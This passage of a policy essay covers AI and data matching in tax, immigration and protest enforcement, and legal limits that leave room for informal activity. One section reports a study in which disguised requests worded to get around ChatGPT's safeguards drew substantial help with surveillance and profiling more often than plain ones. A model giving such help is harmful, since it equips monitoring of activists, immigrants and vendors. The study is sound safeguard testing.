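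Törnberg and colleagues describe part of this change as a move "from rules to associations". Karnataka's tax department applied a rule when it looked for receipts above 40 lakh rupees, and a trader could show that hers were lower. A system that uses associations might flag her because her payments resemble those of people who evaded tax. She can't easily dispute a resemblance, and the official may not be able to explain it.

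### Requests to ChatGPT

Some evidence suggests that people already use language models for political monitoring. Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to translate protest announcements, analyse screenshots of Uyghur activists' posts, and debug code for a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations. It is unclear from this case whether anyone suffered as a result.

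Hussain then tested how readily ChatGPT would help with such work, using 110 requests in seven categories, including planning surveillance systems, profiling people and inferring private facts about them. Half were in plain language, and half used wording meant to get around the model's safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 per cent) and 40 of the 55 disguised ones (73 per cent). It refused the others or answered without substantial help.

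These rates describe Hussain's set of requests and may not hold for others. Hussain refined the requests by trial and error and tested them on a single product between March and May 2026, without knowing which version of the model was answering. One person judged all the answers, although ratings from two other AI models mostly matched those judgments. Some requests also had legitimate uses. The study did not compare ChatGPT's help with the results of a web search, so it is unclear how much the model added. A small police department, or an employer who wants to watch staff, might gain more from such advice than a national police force with its own engineers, which probably gains little.

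### What tax offices run in 2026

Tax offices in India, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam have described new or expanded digital systems in recent months. Few of these systems clearly depend on language models, and several mainly target people much richer than a fruit vendor.

| Country | System | Main targets | How new it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Cross-checks of returns, invoices and goods transport records | Registered businesses | Mostly data matching, with some newer analytics |
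| Pakistan | AI-based notices and factory cameras | Wealthy people and manufacturers | Notices are recent, but their method is undisclosed |
| South Africa | Risk scores, automatic assessments and a digital assistant | All taxpayers | Much of it is older analytics |
| Vietnam | Database of online sales | Online sellers, including over a million small ones | Large database with no stated use of AI |

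Mondal (2026) reports in *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance* that India's tax officials compare income tax returns with GST returns, electronic invoices and the permits that accompany goods in transit. One national platform looks for fake registrations and suspicious chains of tax deductions, and another reports discrepancies in the GST database. India had more than 16.5 million GST taxpayers in May 2026, so the systems cover many small businesses, but an unregistered vendor has no GST returns to compare. Mondal writes that more sophisticated AI "could" find patterns across these records, which suggests that some of the promised AI capability is still only planned.

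Pakistan's claims mostly concern large tax evaders. The head of its tax authority said on 2 December that it was using AI to send 1,000 wealthy people notices asking them to revise their returns, according to The Express Tribune's *FBR uses AI to target the wealthy* (2026). The authority also monitors sugar, cement, fertiliser and tobacco production by camera and plans to extend this to many more industries. Some companies have gone to court to stop it. One businessman complained that the authority monitored four formal hatcheries by camera but ignored 55 outside the formal network. If he is right, the cameras make formal businesses easier to tax and give informal ones another reason to stay informal.

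The South African Revenue Service says it has used AI for more than ten years, longer than today's chatbots have existed. SAnews' *SARS backs government drive to deploy AI for improved public services* (2026), a government news report, lists models that sort 36 million taxpaying entities by risk and predict which debts the office can collect. The office has also assessed more than six million people automatically, and nearly 98 per cent accepted the result. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of accuracy, because people whose assessments are too low have little reason to object. The nearest thing to a language model on the list is Ask Lwazi, an assistant meant to help taxpayers rather than catch them, which handles more than three million enquiries a year.

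Vietnam's system reaches the most small traders. Officials oversee more than a million household businesses and individuals who sell online, and require online marketplaces to withhold tax for them. The tax department has collected records of more than 14 billion online transactions and exchanges data with about 96 banks and 105 delivery companies, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam tightens tax oversight of over 1 million online businesses* (2026).

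Even a complete record of these sales can mislead the department. A customer might pay 100,000 dong for an order, from which the marketplace deducts fees for delivery, advertising and payment. Many household sellers treat what they receive as their revenue, but the tax rules start from the order price. A program that compares the two figures would flag an honest seller who had misunderstood the rule. A language model that could read the marketplace's fee statement might recognise the mistake and prevent a false accusation.

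### American tax records and immigration

In the United States, officials used tax records to look for immigrants, which required only simple data matching. Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax, some under a special taxpayer number. About 3.8 million returns for the 2022 tax year included at least one such number, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long encouraged these people to file and told them their information was confidential. A record of paying tax could also help them apply for permanent residence.

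Congress restricted the sharing of tax information in the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of it. The law is a form of purpose limitation with exceptions, one of which covers criminal investigations. In 2025 the IRS agreed to use that exception to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes what happened next:

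1. ICE sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses.
2. The IRS compared the file with its own records. For most of the matches it found, it relied on a name and a taxpayer number.
3. It did not check those people's addresses against ICE's file, although the law requires a request to include the taxpayer's address. A five- or nine-digit number in the address field was enough, even if the rest read "Unknown Address".
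4. It disclosed 47,289 addresses, about 3.7 per cent of those ICE had asked for. A single ICE employee received them.

In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement, because the law allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. On 8 September the same court upheld an order against the matching procedure the IRS used to carry it out. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

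A separate order from a court in Massachusetts bars ICE from using the addresses it has already received. An appeals court in Boston heard the government's challenge to that order on 7 October. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax return, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. They had apparently not ruled by early December. So for now the agreement stands, but the IRS cannot share addresses in bulk as it did in 2025.

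In September the Supreme Court let the government bring back one such combination of databases, a system that checks voters' citizenship against Social Security records, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*.

Language models could weaken the protection that the September ruling relies on. When a person had to prepare each request, asking for a million addresses was impractical. A model could now draft a million separate requests, each with a plausible reason and the best available address. The law also requires the official who receives an address to be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, which a model cannot be. But an officer might sign thousands of requests without reading them, and a court would have to find that out.

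### Whether immigrants stopped filing

Tax preparers report that many immigrant clients stayed away in 2026. A firm in Wheaton, Maryland, lost more than 550 regular clients, about 15 per cent, according to *US Going Deeper Into The Red*. 23ABC's *Tax Season 2026* (2026) describes a preparer in a farming area of California who lost about a third of her clients. Some had called to say they did not want to give the government their address.

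These accounts make it likely that filing fell, but they cannot show by how much or what share of the fall the data sharing caused. Some clients may have left the country or filed without help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ICE also made nearly 20,000 arrests in Washington, Maryland and Virginia in a little over a year, almost five times as many as in the last full year of Joe Biden's presidency. Immigrant parents lost some tax benefits too, according to Asenjo Dominguez in *Trump's Immigration Crackdown Could Cost Up to $479bn in Lost Taxes*, which made filing less worthwhile even for people who were not afraid.

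The published revenue figures are projections. The research group ITEP calculates that each 10-percentage-point fall in undocumented immigrants' income tax compliance would cost federal, state and local governments $9.5 billion a year. Marketplace (2025) reported an estimate by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, that unpaid tax could rise by $25 billion a year. That estimate assumed that more people would leave payroll jobs as well as stop filing tax returns.

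Evidence that people have moved into cash work is much weaker. ITEP mentioned the possibility but did not try to measure it. Many undocumented immigrants work on ordinary payrolls under false or borrowed Social Security numbers, so their employers deduct tax from their wages. If data sharing leads them to move to jobs that pay cash, the informal economy will grow, the government will lose the tax, and the workers will lose some legal protection.

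In September the IRS released a draft tax return that asks about citizenship for the first time, according to Law360's *IRS Floats Tax Return Form With Question About Citizenship*. If the question stays on the form, people whom the court rulings had reassured may decide not to file next season.

### When most flags are wrong

The IRS was looking for people on a list. A tax office that screens everyone faces a different problem, because most of the people it checks have done nothing wrong. Suppose it screens 10 million traders, of whom 2 per cent, or 200,000, owe tax they have not paid. Its system catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 9.8 million. It therefore produces 190,000 correct flags and 294,000 false ones. The share of flags that are correct is:

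*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the share of traders who owe tax, *s* is the share of those traders the system catches, and *f* is the share of the other traders it wrongly flags. In this case the result is 39 per cent.

| System | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 3% | 190,000 | 294,000 | 39 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 3% | 198,000 | 294,000 | 40 |
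| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 190,000 | 98,000 | 66 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 190,000 | 9,800 | 95 |

The result depends mostly on how often honest traders are mistaken for evaders, because there are 49 honest traders for every one who owes tax. Catching more evaders hardly changes it. An office that reports catching 99 per cent of evaders therefore gives little idea of how many honest traders will receive a notice.

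The same software's flags are correct much more often in a group where more people owe tax. If 20 per cent of the traders owed tax, about 89 per cent of the flags from the system in the top row would be correct. This is one reason to try such tools on large firms with suspicious accounts before using them on every market stall.

A language model could also check the flags before anyone sends a notice. Suppose it reads each flagged trader's file, clears 80 per cent of the false flags and wrongly clears 5 per cent of the correct ones. That leaves 180,500 correct flags and 58,800 false ones, so 75 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. The second check helps only if it has information that the first lacked. If neither check can distinguish a cousin's loan repayment from a sale, the model may confirm the mistake and write a convincing explanation of it.

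### Too many flags for the staff

An office that can investigate 50,000 cases a year would need almost ten years to deal with the 484,000 flags in the first row. If it started with the largest amounts, it might never reach most fruit vendors. It could instead send everyone it flagged an automatic letter and wait for them to prove their innocence. If each flagged trader who owed nothing spent two days sorting through old payments, together they would lose 588,000 working days.

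The Express Tribune reports that Pakistan's tax authority fell 230 billion rupees short of its target, partly because staff could not make full use of the data from the four industries it monitors. A language model might help them read the data, but officials would still have to visit factories and defend assessments in court.

Letters can also raise filing much more than revenue. In a field experiment with small firms in Indonesia, *Location Matters* (2025) found that warnings about enforcement raised the share of firms filing a return by over 20 percentage points, but increased payments by only about $2.71 a month, or roughly $33 a year, for each firm. Handling one dispute could easily cost the tax office that much. The office may still want the returns as records for later years.

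### Paperwork done by machine

AI could also make it cheaper to obey the rules. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems will be able to follow changes in the law, file reports and correspond with regulators at low cost. They focus mainly on companies that develop AI, but automated compliance may matter more to a shop with no accountant.

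On Waseem's assumptions, AI would have to cut the smallest firms' digital reporting costs by roughly 85 per cent for the reporting to benefit society. A cut that large is conceivable if a shopkeeper could photograph her receipts and let a free assistant do the rest. Cheaper paperwork could also let someone like the peanut seller register instead of closing her stall, though AI would not reduce the tax itself.

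O'Keefe and Frazier expect some compliance costs to remain after automation, particularly those of physical tasks. They propose that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them. For small traders, this would mean delaying compulsory electronic invoices until a reliable AI assistant was available on an ordinary phone. A government would have to test the assistant with shopkeepers, because a tool that works for an accountant may fail for someone who reads with difficulty or has no receipts from suppliers.

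Who runs the assistant can also affect what people ask it. Pakistan's tax authority expects AI agents to act for both the tax office and businesses, so that nobody will need a tax consultant. But an unregistered trader may hesitate to ask the tax office's own assistant whether she should have registered three years ago.

### Hiding and missing records

People who want to evade tax can use the same models to invent plausible explanations for payments or help produce paperwork for purchases that never happened. Large firms probably have more to gain from this than street vendors, since they can offset discovered sales with false costs. Companies in Ecuador seem to have done this before language models were available.

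*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why more data may not help. Suppose a tax office audits vegetable sellers less often than clothes sellers but lets traders state what they sell. Some clothes sellers will call themselves vegetable sellers. The office can check what they say, but checking uses money it could have spent on audits. In some cases the data are worthless to the office, though they would have been useful if everyone had told the truth. The problem is less serious for invoices that buyer and seller both report than for a form that only the trader fills in.

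There is also little text for a model to process about a vendor who takes cash and buys her fruit from a farmer without an invoice. The same lack of records weakened the scoring formula in Senegal. Photographs of the vendor's stall might supply some of the missing information, but any estimate of her sales would be a guess.

Vendors who leave records could use AI to answer the tax office. If an assistant can write a good appeal in a minute, an office that sends 484,000 notices may receive hundreds of thousands of appeals. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best if regulators responsibly automate their own work too. The tax office could use a model to sort the appeals, but an official would still have to settle those that depend on facts missing from the records, such as whether a cousin's payment was for fruit.

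## Should some rules stay unenforced?

A tax office that can sort appeals cheaply can also afford to send more notices. As the cost of each case falls, officials will no longer leave breaches alone for lack of money, and they will have to choose which ones to ignore. Legal scholars were debating that choice long before language models. *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) gave examples such as cameras that photograph cars running red lights, bars that record customers' driving licences, and programs that search the web for illegally copied songs.

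Mulligan used "perfect enforcement" to cover preventing, detecting and correcting every breach. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, argues that prevention should be treated separately. A fine for drunk driving means that people "shouldn't" do it, while a car that will not start for a drunk driver means that they "can't". Most monitoring of payments and movements only detects breaches, but a payment app that rejects unlicensed traders would prevent breaches.

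### Arguments for leaving gaps

Many laws would be intolerable if officials enforced them strictly. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators write laws on the unstated assumption that police will be lenient. In an earlier study of automated traffic enforcement, they found that a strict system could issue 500 tickets for a one-hour drive.

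Timo Rademacher, a law professor in Hanover, makes a similar argument in *Brauchen wir ein „Recht“ auf Rechtsverstoß?* (2020), a press release from the Daimler und Benz Stiftung, which funded his research. He says that many laws are stricter than a well-functioning society needs, and that full enforcement was unthinkable when legislators passed them. He thinks legislators who now want to make breaches impossible should have to explain why. They could also give some rules an expiry date and then reassess them.

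Governments could rewrite a law instead of leaving it unenforced. If police ignore anyone driving less than 10 kilometres an hour over the limit, the government could raise the limit by 10, and visitors would know the rule as well as locals do. A city that offers 1,000 licences to 10,000 street vendors could issue more. But legislators cannot foresee every case, such as a driver who speeds to get an injured passenger to hospital.

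Hartzog and colleagues propose that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep another slow and carried out by people. In Modesto, California, a police officer checked about 40 possible red-light violations that a camera company sent him each morning, and rejected about a fifth of them. Such checks can catch mistakes, but slowness by itself only reduces the number of cases and does not ensure that the remaining ones deserve a penalty.

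Thomas (2024) argues that a state may have a duty not to enforce its own law to the maximum, even if it has the resources to do so and the law is not obviously unjust. Other considerations could override this duty.

Another argument is that lawbreaking has led to reform. Rich points to three American cases. Mildred and Richard Loving broke Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, Gregory Lee Johnson burned a flag in Texas, and John Geddes Lawrence and Tyrone Garner had sex in a private home when Texas prohibited it between men. The Supreme Court struck down each law after people convicted under it appealed. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, made the same point about segregated buses in a 2010 post, arguing that Rosa Parks would never have reached the front of the bus if technology had made disobedience impossible.

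These cases are better arguments against prevention than against detection, because the authorities had caught all these people and their convictions gave the courts something to review. Rich adds that a trial lets the public see a law at work and object to it, whereas people may not know that the government has removed an option. A vendor whose payment app rejects her because she has no licence might blame the app, and she would have no conviction to appeal.

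Lax enforcement can also help people find out that a rule is unnecessary. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of blasphemy laws. Many Western countries stopped enforcing them in the 1970s and 1980s, and many of those countries later repealed them. He compares breaches of the law to genetic mutations, which are mostly useless or harmful but give evolution something to select from. The analogy is limited, as he partly acknowledges, because evolution favours what survives, which may not be just.

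The difficulty is knowing which breaches to protect. In *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, Re (2016) explores this problem through a fictional speech, set in 2031, about a machine that reports almost every crime. Some people in the story want the machine to detect only one crime in three, so that society still has room to discover its mistakes. The speaker asks how anyone could explain to the victims that detection was left to chance.

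Resistance to an unjust government also depends on some rules going unenforced. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that limits on human attention have always kept enforcement partial, and that AI agents could remove those limits. The agents could police online conversation and punish people before those people could challenge a law in court. Kolt also warns that the agents would give great power to the government or company that controlled them.

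Existing rights may not prevent perfect enforcement. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, an American law review article, argues that the US Constitution's limits on searches do little against technology that detects illegal goods but reveals nothing else. On this view, the government could lawfully scan every home with a device that reported only contraband.

Defenders of enforcement reply that citizens of a democracy can use elections and courts instead of breaking the law, and that a gap in enforcement that protects a dissident may also protect someone planning a massacre. Re's speaker says that before the machine existed, crime created "a million little tyrannies". These are serious arguments where courts are independent, but not in Xinjiang or Iran. Even in a democracy, the government's databases would remain if an authoritarian government replaced it. An authoritarian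 government is unlikely to preserve gaps on principle, so people who want legal limits on monitoring have to pass them before one takes power.

Finally, penalties can fall hardest on people who cannot afford to comply. FairPlay's chief executive argues in TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement* that total enforcement would destroy informal work such as unlicensed vending, often without giving workers an alternative. This is a forecast in an opinion article, but it is consistent with the example of the peanut seller who closes her stall.

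A government could answer this objection by lowering registration fees and matching fines to income, as Finland does for many offences. But a poor vendor needs the lower fees before the city detects her, and a finance ministry may be more willing to buy detection software than to give up revenue.

### Arguments for closing them

People do not benefit equally from lax enforcement. An inspector who is free to overlook breaches can excuse his cousin and punish a stranger for the same thing. Hartzog and colleagues, who want to preserve police discretion, admit that officers have used it against racial minorities. They cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argues that automated traffic enforcement could reduce this harm because police often use minor traffic offences as an excuse to stop drivers and look for something else.

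Even unbiased enforcement can seem unfair if it is rare. *Extreme Traffic Enforcement*, by the American Civil Liberties Union, suggests that drivers resent speeding fines partly because the police punish so few speeders that getting caught seems random. A vendor who loses her cart while fifty others keep theirs may feel the same.

Unenforced rules also create opportunities for bribery. Officers in Utrecht could take bribes to ignore Catholic services because the law let them act at any time. Catholics would have had no reason to pay if the city had repealed the ban. If a machine had reported every service to the officers' superiors, the officers would have found it harder to ignore the services in exchange for money.

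Other gaps in enforcement hurt people who never chose them, including honest taxpayers, who have to make up for other people's evasion. Suppose a town needs 1,000 a month from 100 traders who earn the same, so each owes 10. If 40 pay nothing, each of the other 60 must pay 16.67. This would be less unfair if the 40 were too poor to owe much, but not if they included the owners of large shops.

*The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, an essay by the lawyer Steven Foster in Anchoring Truths, gives a good summary of the general case for perfect enforcement, then argues against it. On this view, if a law is just, nobody has a right to break it, and a machine could apply it to everyone alike. If a law is bad, enforcing it against everyone would annoy voters so much that politicians would have to change it. Foster objects that people who obey only because the state is always watching do not learn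 to behave well, and that a tyrant could take over the system.

Much of the disagreement disappears when each rule is considered separately. Lax enforcement of wage and safety law exposes workers to harm by more powerful employers, whereas tolerating unlicensed street vendors mostly benefits the vendors and their customers, though it may take some trade from nearby shopkeepers. The strongest objection to tolerating these vendors is that the city should license them instead, but that objection depends on whether governments actually change rules that become painful to enforce.

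### Fresno's water meters

Fresno, California, restricts when households may water their gardens. By 2013 it had smart meters that could detect almost every breach, but it still relied on inspectors. In the summer of 2016 about 68 per cent of households seem to have broken the rules at least once, and the city penalised 0.4 per cent of violations.

In *Man versus Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) report a randomised experiment with nearly 100,000 households, which ran from July to September 2018. They assigned some households to automated enforcement using the city's water meters and left others to the inspectors. They also varied the size of the fines and the amount of water use that triggered them.

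| Measure | Effect of automated enforcement |
|---|---|
| Households fined | 14.3%, up from 0.1% |
| Violations | 17% fewer |
| Summer water use | About 3% lower |
| Households calling the water department | 654% more |
| Calls identifiable as complaints or disputes | 1,102% more |

The meters saved water, but the complaints helped to end the experiment. Fresno suspended the fines, weakened the watering rules and finally adopted new rules that essentially outlawed automated enforcement. It then went back to its inspectors. The prediction that full enforcement forces repeal was half right, because Fresno relaxed its rules but also returned to enforcing them only partly.

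Lower fines did not reduce the complaints, so people may have objected to the automatic detection itself or found even the lower fines too high. The meters reduced water use by about the same percentage in rich and poor households, but wealthier households complained more often, so the pressure for repeal came disproportionately from the people who could most easily have paid.

American drivers have rebelled in similar ways. In the 1970s the government briefly required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until the occupants fastened their seat belts. Rich recounts that Congress responded to the outcry by forbidding the government to require such devices. Arizona introduced speed cameras across the state in October 2008, partly to fill a hole in its budget, and ended the programme in July 2010, according to Askland (2015).

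Lawn and car owners are numerous and can vote, and few are ashamed of watering on the wrong day. Re's story depicts the outcome for people with less influence. The machine publishes offenders' names, and the stigma makes it hard for them to campaign against the law. Wealthy offenders ask officials for mercy instead of reform. The public is alarmed to learn how much crime there is, and as frightened people stop offending, the state has the resources to punish the rest.

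The story is invented, but it illustrates the political power that Fresno's residents had and others may lack. Traders in Brazil and Karnataka also won concessions, with help from opposition politicians and the threat of a strike. A small, unpopular congregation has no comparable power, and the residents of Urumqi whose phones the police searched could not safely complain. Full enforcement probably does lead to reform when it hurts many voters at once, but it is a poor way to correct a law that hurts only a few people whom the majority dislikes.

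### Rules that leave room on purpose

A government can use legal rules to leave room for some informal activity, instead of relying on officials' discretion. Seven such rules apply at different steps between an activity and a penalty.

| Rule | Legal status in December 2026 | Step it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-free thresholds and presumptive taxes | In force in many countries, including India and Brazil | Compare |
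| India's Street Vendors Act | In force since 2014 | Act |
| Laws requiring shops to accept cash | In force in Norway and parts of the United States, among other places | Record |
| Offline digital euro | A plan, with no digital euros yet in circulation | Record |
| Purpose limitation | In force across the EU since 2018, with exceptions | Compare |
| EU limits on live face recognition | In force since February 2025, with exceptions | Identify |
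| US guidance on arrests at places of worship | Withdrawn in January 2025 | Act |

### Thresholds and fixed taxes

When a vendor's sales fall below a tax-free threshold, a record of them does her no harm, because she owes nothing even if the tax office knows her exact takings. A presumptive tax gives slightly larger businesses similar protection, since officials who charge every small stall the same amount don't need to count each stall's sales.

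The best evidence that this works comes from the Brazilian programme that raised registration by about 11 per cent once it cut taxes as well as fees. The programme still runs, and it charges very small businesses a fixed monthly amount that also earns the owner a state pension, so owners gain something by registering.

Thresholds also create a problem for traders just above them. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps 10 per cent of her sales as profit and has to pay 1 per cent of all her sales in tax once they pass 40 lakh (4 million) rupees. At exactly 40 lakh she pays nothing and earns 4 lakh. If *S* is the amount she sells after registering, she is better off than at the threshold only if:

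0.10 × *S* − 0.01 × *S* > 4 lakh, or *S* > 44.4 lakh

A trader with sales of 42 lakh would earn less than she would with sales of 40 lakh, so she has a reason to turn customers away or take the last 2 lakh in cash. Taxing only the sales above the threshold would remove this drop in earnings, but the government would collect less revenue. Vietnam is still debating where to set its thresholds. Any threshold protects a trader only if the tax office can tell her sales from her relatives' loan repayments, which Karnataka's tax office could not do.

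### A right to a place on the pavement

India's Street Vendors Act of 2014 tries to replace tolerance of street vendors with a legal right to trade. Each city must set up a committee, at least 40 per cent of whose members represent vendors, and survey its vendors at least every five years. It must then give them certificates and find room for them, up to a limit of 2.5 per cent of the local population. The city may not evict anyone the law covers until it has finished the survey and issued the certificates. After that, it must give certified vendors 30 days' notice before moving them. If inspectors seize perishable goods, they must return them on the day the vendor claims them.

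The act thus protects vendors through the same survey that identifies them to the city, whereas being on record usually puts people at risk. In a city of one million people, the limit allows for 25,000 vendors. If the survey finds 40,000, the law gives the other 15,000 much weaker protection, and the city has their names. Vendors on railway land, including station platforms, get no protection at all.

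There is little good evidence that the act has reduced evictions. Cities have issued certificates so unevenly that many vendors still depend on the mayor's tolerance despite having a legal right. A vendor can go to court, but she may lose several weeks' earnings before a judge hears her case.

### Banknotes and digital cash

Massachusetts has required shops to accept cash since 1978, and New York City since 2020. Norway strengthened its own cash rule in October 2024. These laws protect customers who have no bank account or don't want a record of what they buy. They also help keep cash in everyday use, which indirectly protects traders who might want to go back to it.

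There is little evidence on what these laws achieve, and requiring shops to accept cash doesn't ensure that shoppers carry it. Surin's market vendors already had that problem. Some governments also restrict large cash payments. From July 2027, EU law will ban cash payments of more than €10,000 to businesses, a limit too high to affect fruit vendors.

Digital money can be private too, if its designers want that. In 1983 the American cryptographer David Chaum published a way for a bank to issue digital coins without being able to trace who spent them. The bank has a public number *e* and a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by another large public number.

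1. The customer's phone makes up a random serial number *m* for the coin and a second random number *r*. It sends the bank *m* × *r*ᵉ, which hides *m*.
2. The bank takes the coin's value from her account and signs what it has received by raising it to the power *d*. The result is *m*ᵈ × *r*.
3. The phone divides by *r* and is left with *m*ᵈ, the bank's signature on a serial number that the bank has never seen.
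4. She pays a shop with *m* and *m*ᵈ. The shop sends them to the bank, which checks its signature and makes sure that nobody has spent the same coin before.

The bank knows the coin is genuine and which shop deposited it, but not which customer withdrew it. Chaum's method would therefore hide a donor to a banned congregation from the bank, but it would show the bank everything a fruit vendor received in digital coins.

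The European Central Bank's planned digital euro would handle offline payments differently from online ones. Under the law that the European Commission proposed in 2023, two phones or cards close to each other would exchange the money directly, and neither the central bank nor a commercial bank would see the individual payment. A customer's bank would see only how much she loaded onto her device or moved back to her account, though it would still see her online payments.

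No one yet knows whether this would work in practice. The central bank has said it could issue the first digital euros in 2029 if the necessary law passes in time. The design would probably protect shoppers' privacy more than traders'. A shopper who gave €20 offline to a mosque would leave no record linking her to it. If a vendor took €200 offline and moved it to her bank account each evening, her bank would not know who bought her fruit, but it could add up her deposits. She could avoid that by spending the money offline, for example with a wholesaler.

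### Limits on using records and faces

Purpose limitation applies when data is compared. It is part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also requires organisations to build it into their systems' default settings, as Custers notes. But the regulation lets governments make exceptions for taxation, crime and national security, the purposes that matter most to an informal trader or a dissident.

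The court order against bulk matching of American tax records is fairly good evidence that such a rule can work if someone sues. But the immigration agency already had thousands of addresses by then, which suggests that courts can be slow. Strict limits can also block helpful uses of data, such as Togo's use of its voter registry for aid.

The EU's AI Act partly blocks the identification step. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes. Even then, a court or independent authority must usually approve each use beforehand, and the country must have passed a law permitting it. The act also bans systems that use people's faces or other physical features to guess their religion or political opinions.

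The EU AI Act limits police use of facial recognition less strictly on recordings than on live video. Police who photograph a protest and identify people afterwards come under a different set of rules, which the EU has postponed until December 2027. The act does not apply to national security or military uses. If the act had applied to Nikolay Glukhin's case, using live cameras to find him on the metro for a minor protest offence would probably have been unlawful, but identifying him from Telegram screenshots would have been less clearly so.

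Hungary provided an early test of the EU's AI Act. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended them. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Civil liberties groups argued that the law broke the AI Act. Police banned the Budapest march that June, but by most estimates well over 100,000 people attended anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise them. The Act may have made the police more cautious, but the size of the crowd explains their decision at least as well.

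### Arrests at places of worship

For years the US government told immigration officers to avoid arrests in or near places of worship. It issued guidance in 2011 and expanded it in 2021 to cover more kinds of places, with exceptions for emergencies and threats. The guidance did not make anyone's presence in the country legal or remove any information from a database. An officer who knew when and where a man attended Mass was still supposed to avoid arresting him there.

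The Trump administration withdrew the guidance on 20 January 2025, its first day in office, and told officers to use common sense. It could do this by memo, without a vote in Congress, because the protection was a written policy of restraint and had never been a law. The confidentiality of tax records has been harder to remove because it is in a statute.

Religious groups sued, with mixed results. In February 2025 a federal judge in Maryland temporarily restored much of the protection for the Quaker, Baptist and Sikh congregations in one case. In April a judge in Washington refused to do the same for a larger group of denominations. Congregations in that case reported falling attendance, but the judge was not persuaded that the change in guidance had caused it. Immigrants who feared arrest anywhere might have stayed home even if officers had promised not to enter the church.

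That reasoning also makes it hard to measure how well the old guidance worked. If officers rarely made arrests at churches before 2025, the guidance may have restrained them, or they may have preferred to avoid the publicity. Attendance may be a better measure than arrests, because the guidance helps worshippers only if they believe officers will follow it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to keep its limit on government surveillance through a contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, describes the dispute. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any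 lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington.

According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the government argued mainly that the armed forces should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. There is a democratic case for this position. Congress and the courts decide what surveillance is lawful, and voters can remove politicians who get it wrong but not a company's executives. It would also be risky for a military to need a supplier's permission during a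 crisis.

On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The court ruled on the department's power to exclude a supplier and did not decide whether mass surveillance of Americans would be lawful.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with a California court's ruling on a parallel designation. That court found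 in August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court takes the case.

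Anthropic's clause works like purpose limitation, but a supplier imposes it instead of a legislature. It blocks the comparing step by withholding a tool that could read and combine records about millions of people. It affects only lawful surveillance, because a contract for "any lawful use" already excludes the rest. Lawful surveillance could still be extensive. American agencies, for example, have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and Congress wrote most of the relevant law before software could read such data on everyone at once.

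One company's contract is also a weak barrier, since the Pentagon can buy a model from a competitor that accepts the Pentagon's terms or use one whose code is public. Anthropic could also relax its own policy, as it had already done for national security work. Congress could write a similar limit into law, which would bind every supplier and agency and answer the government's objection that a private company should not decide how the state may use its tools.
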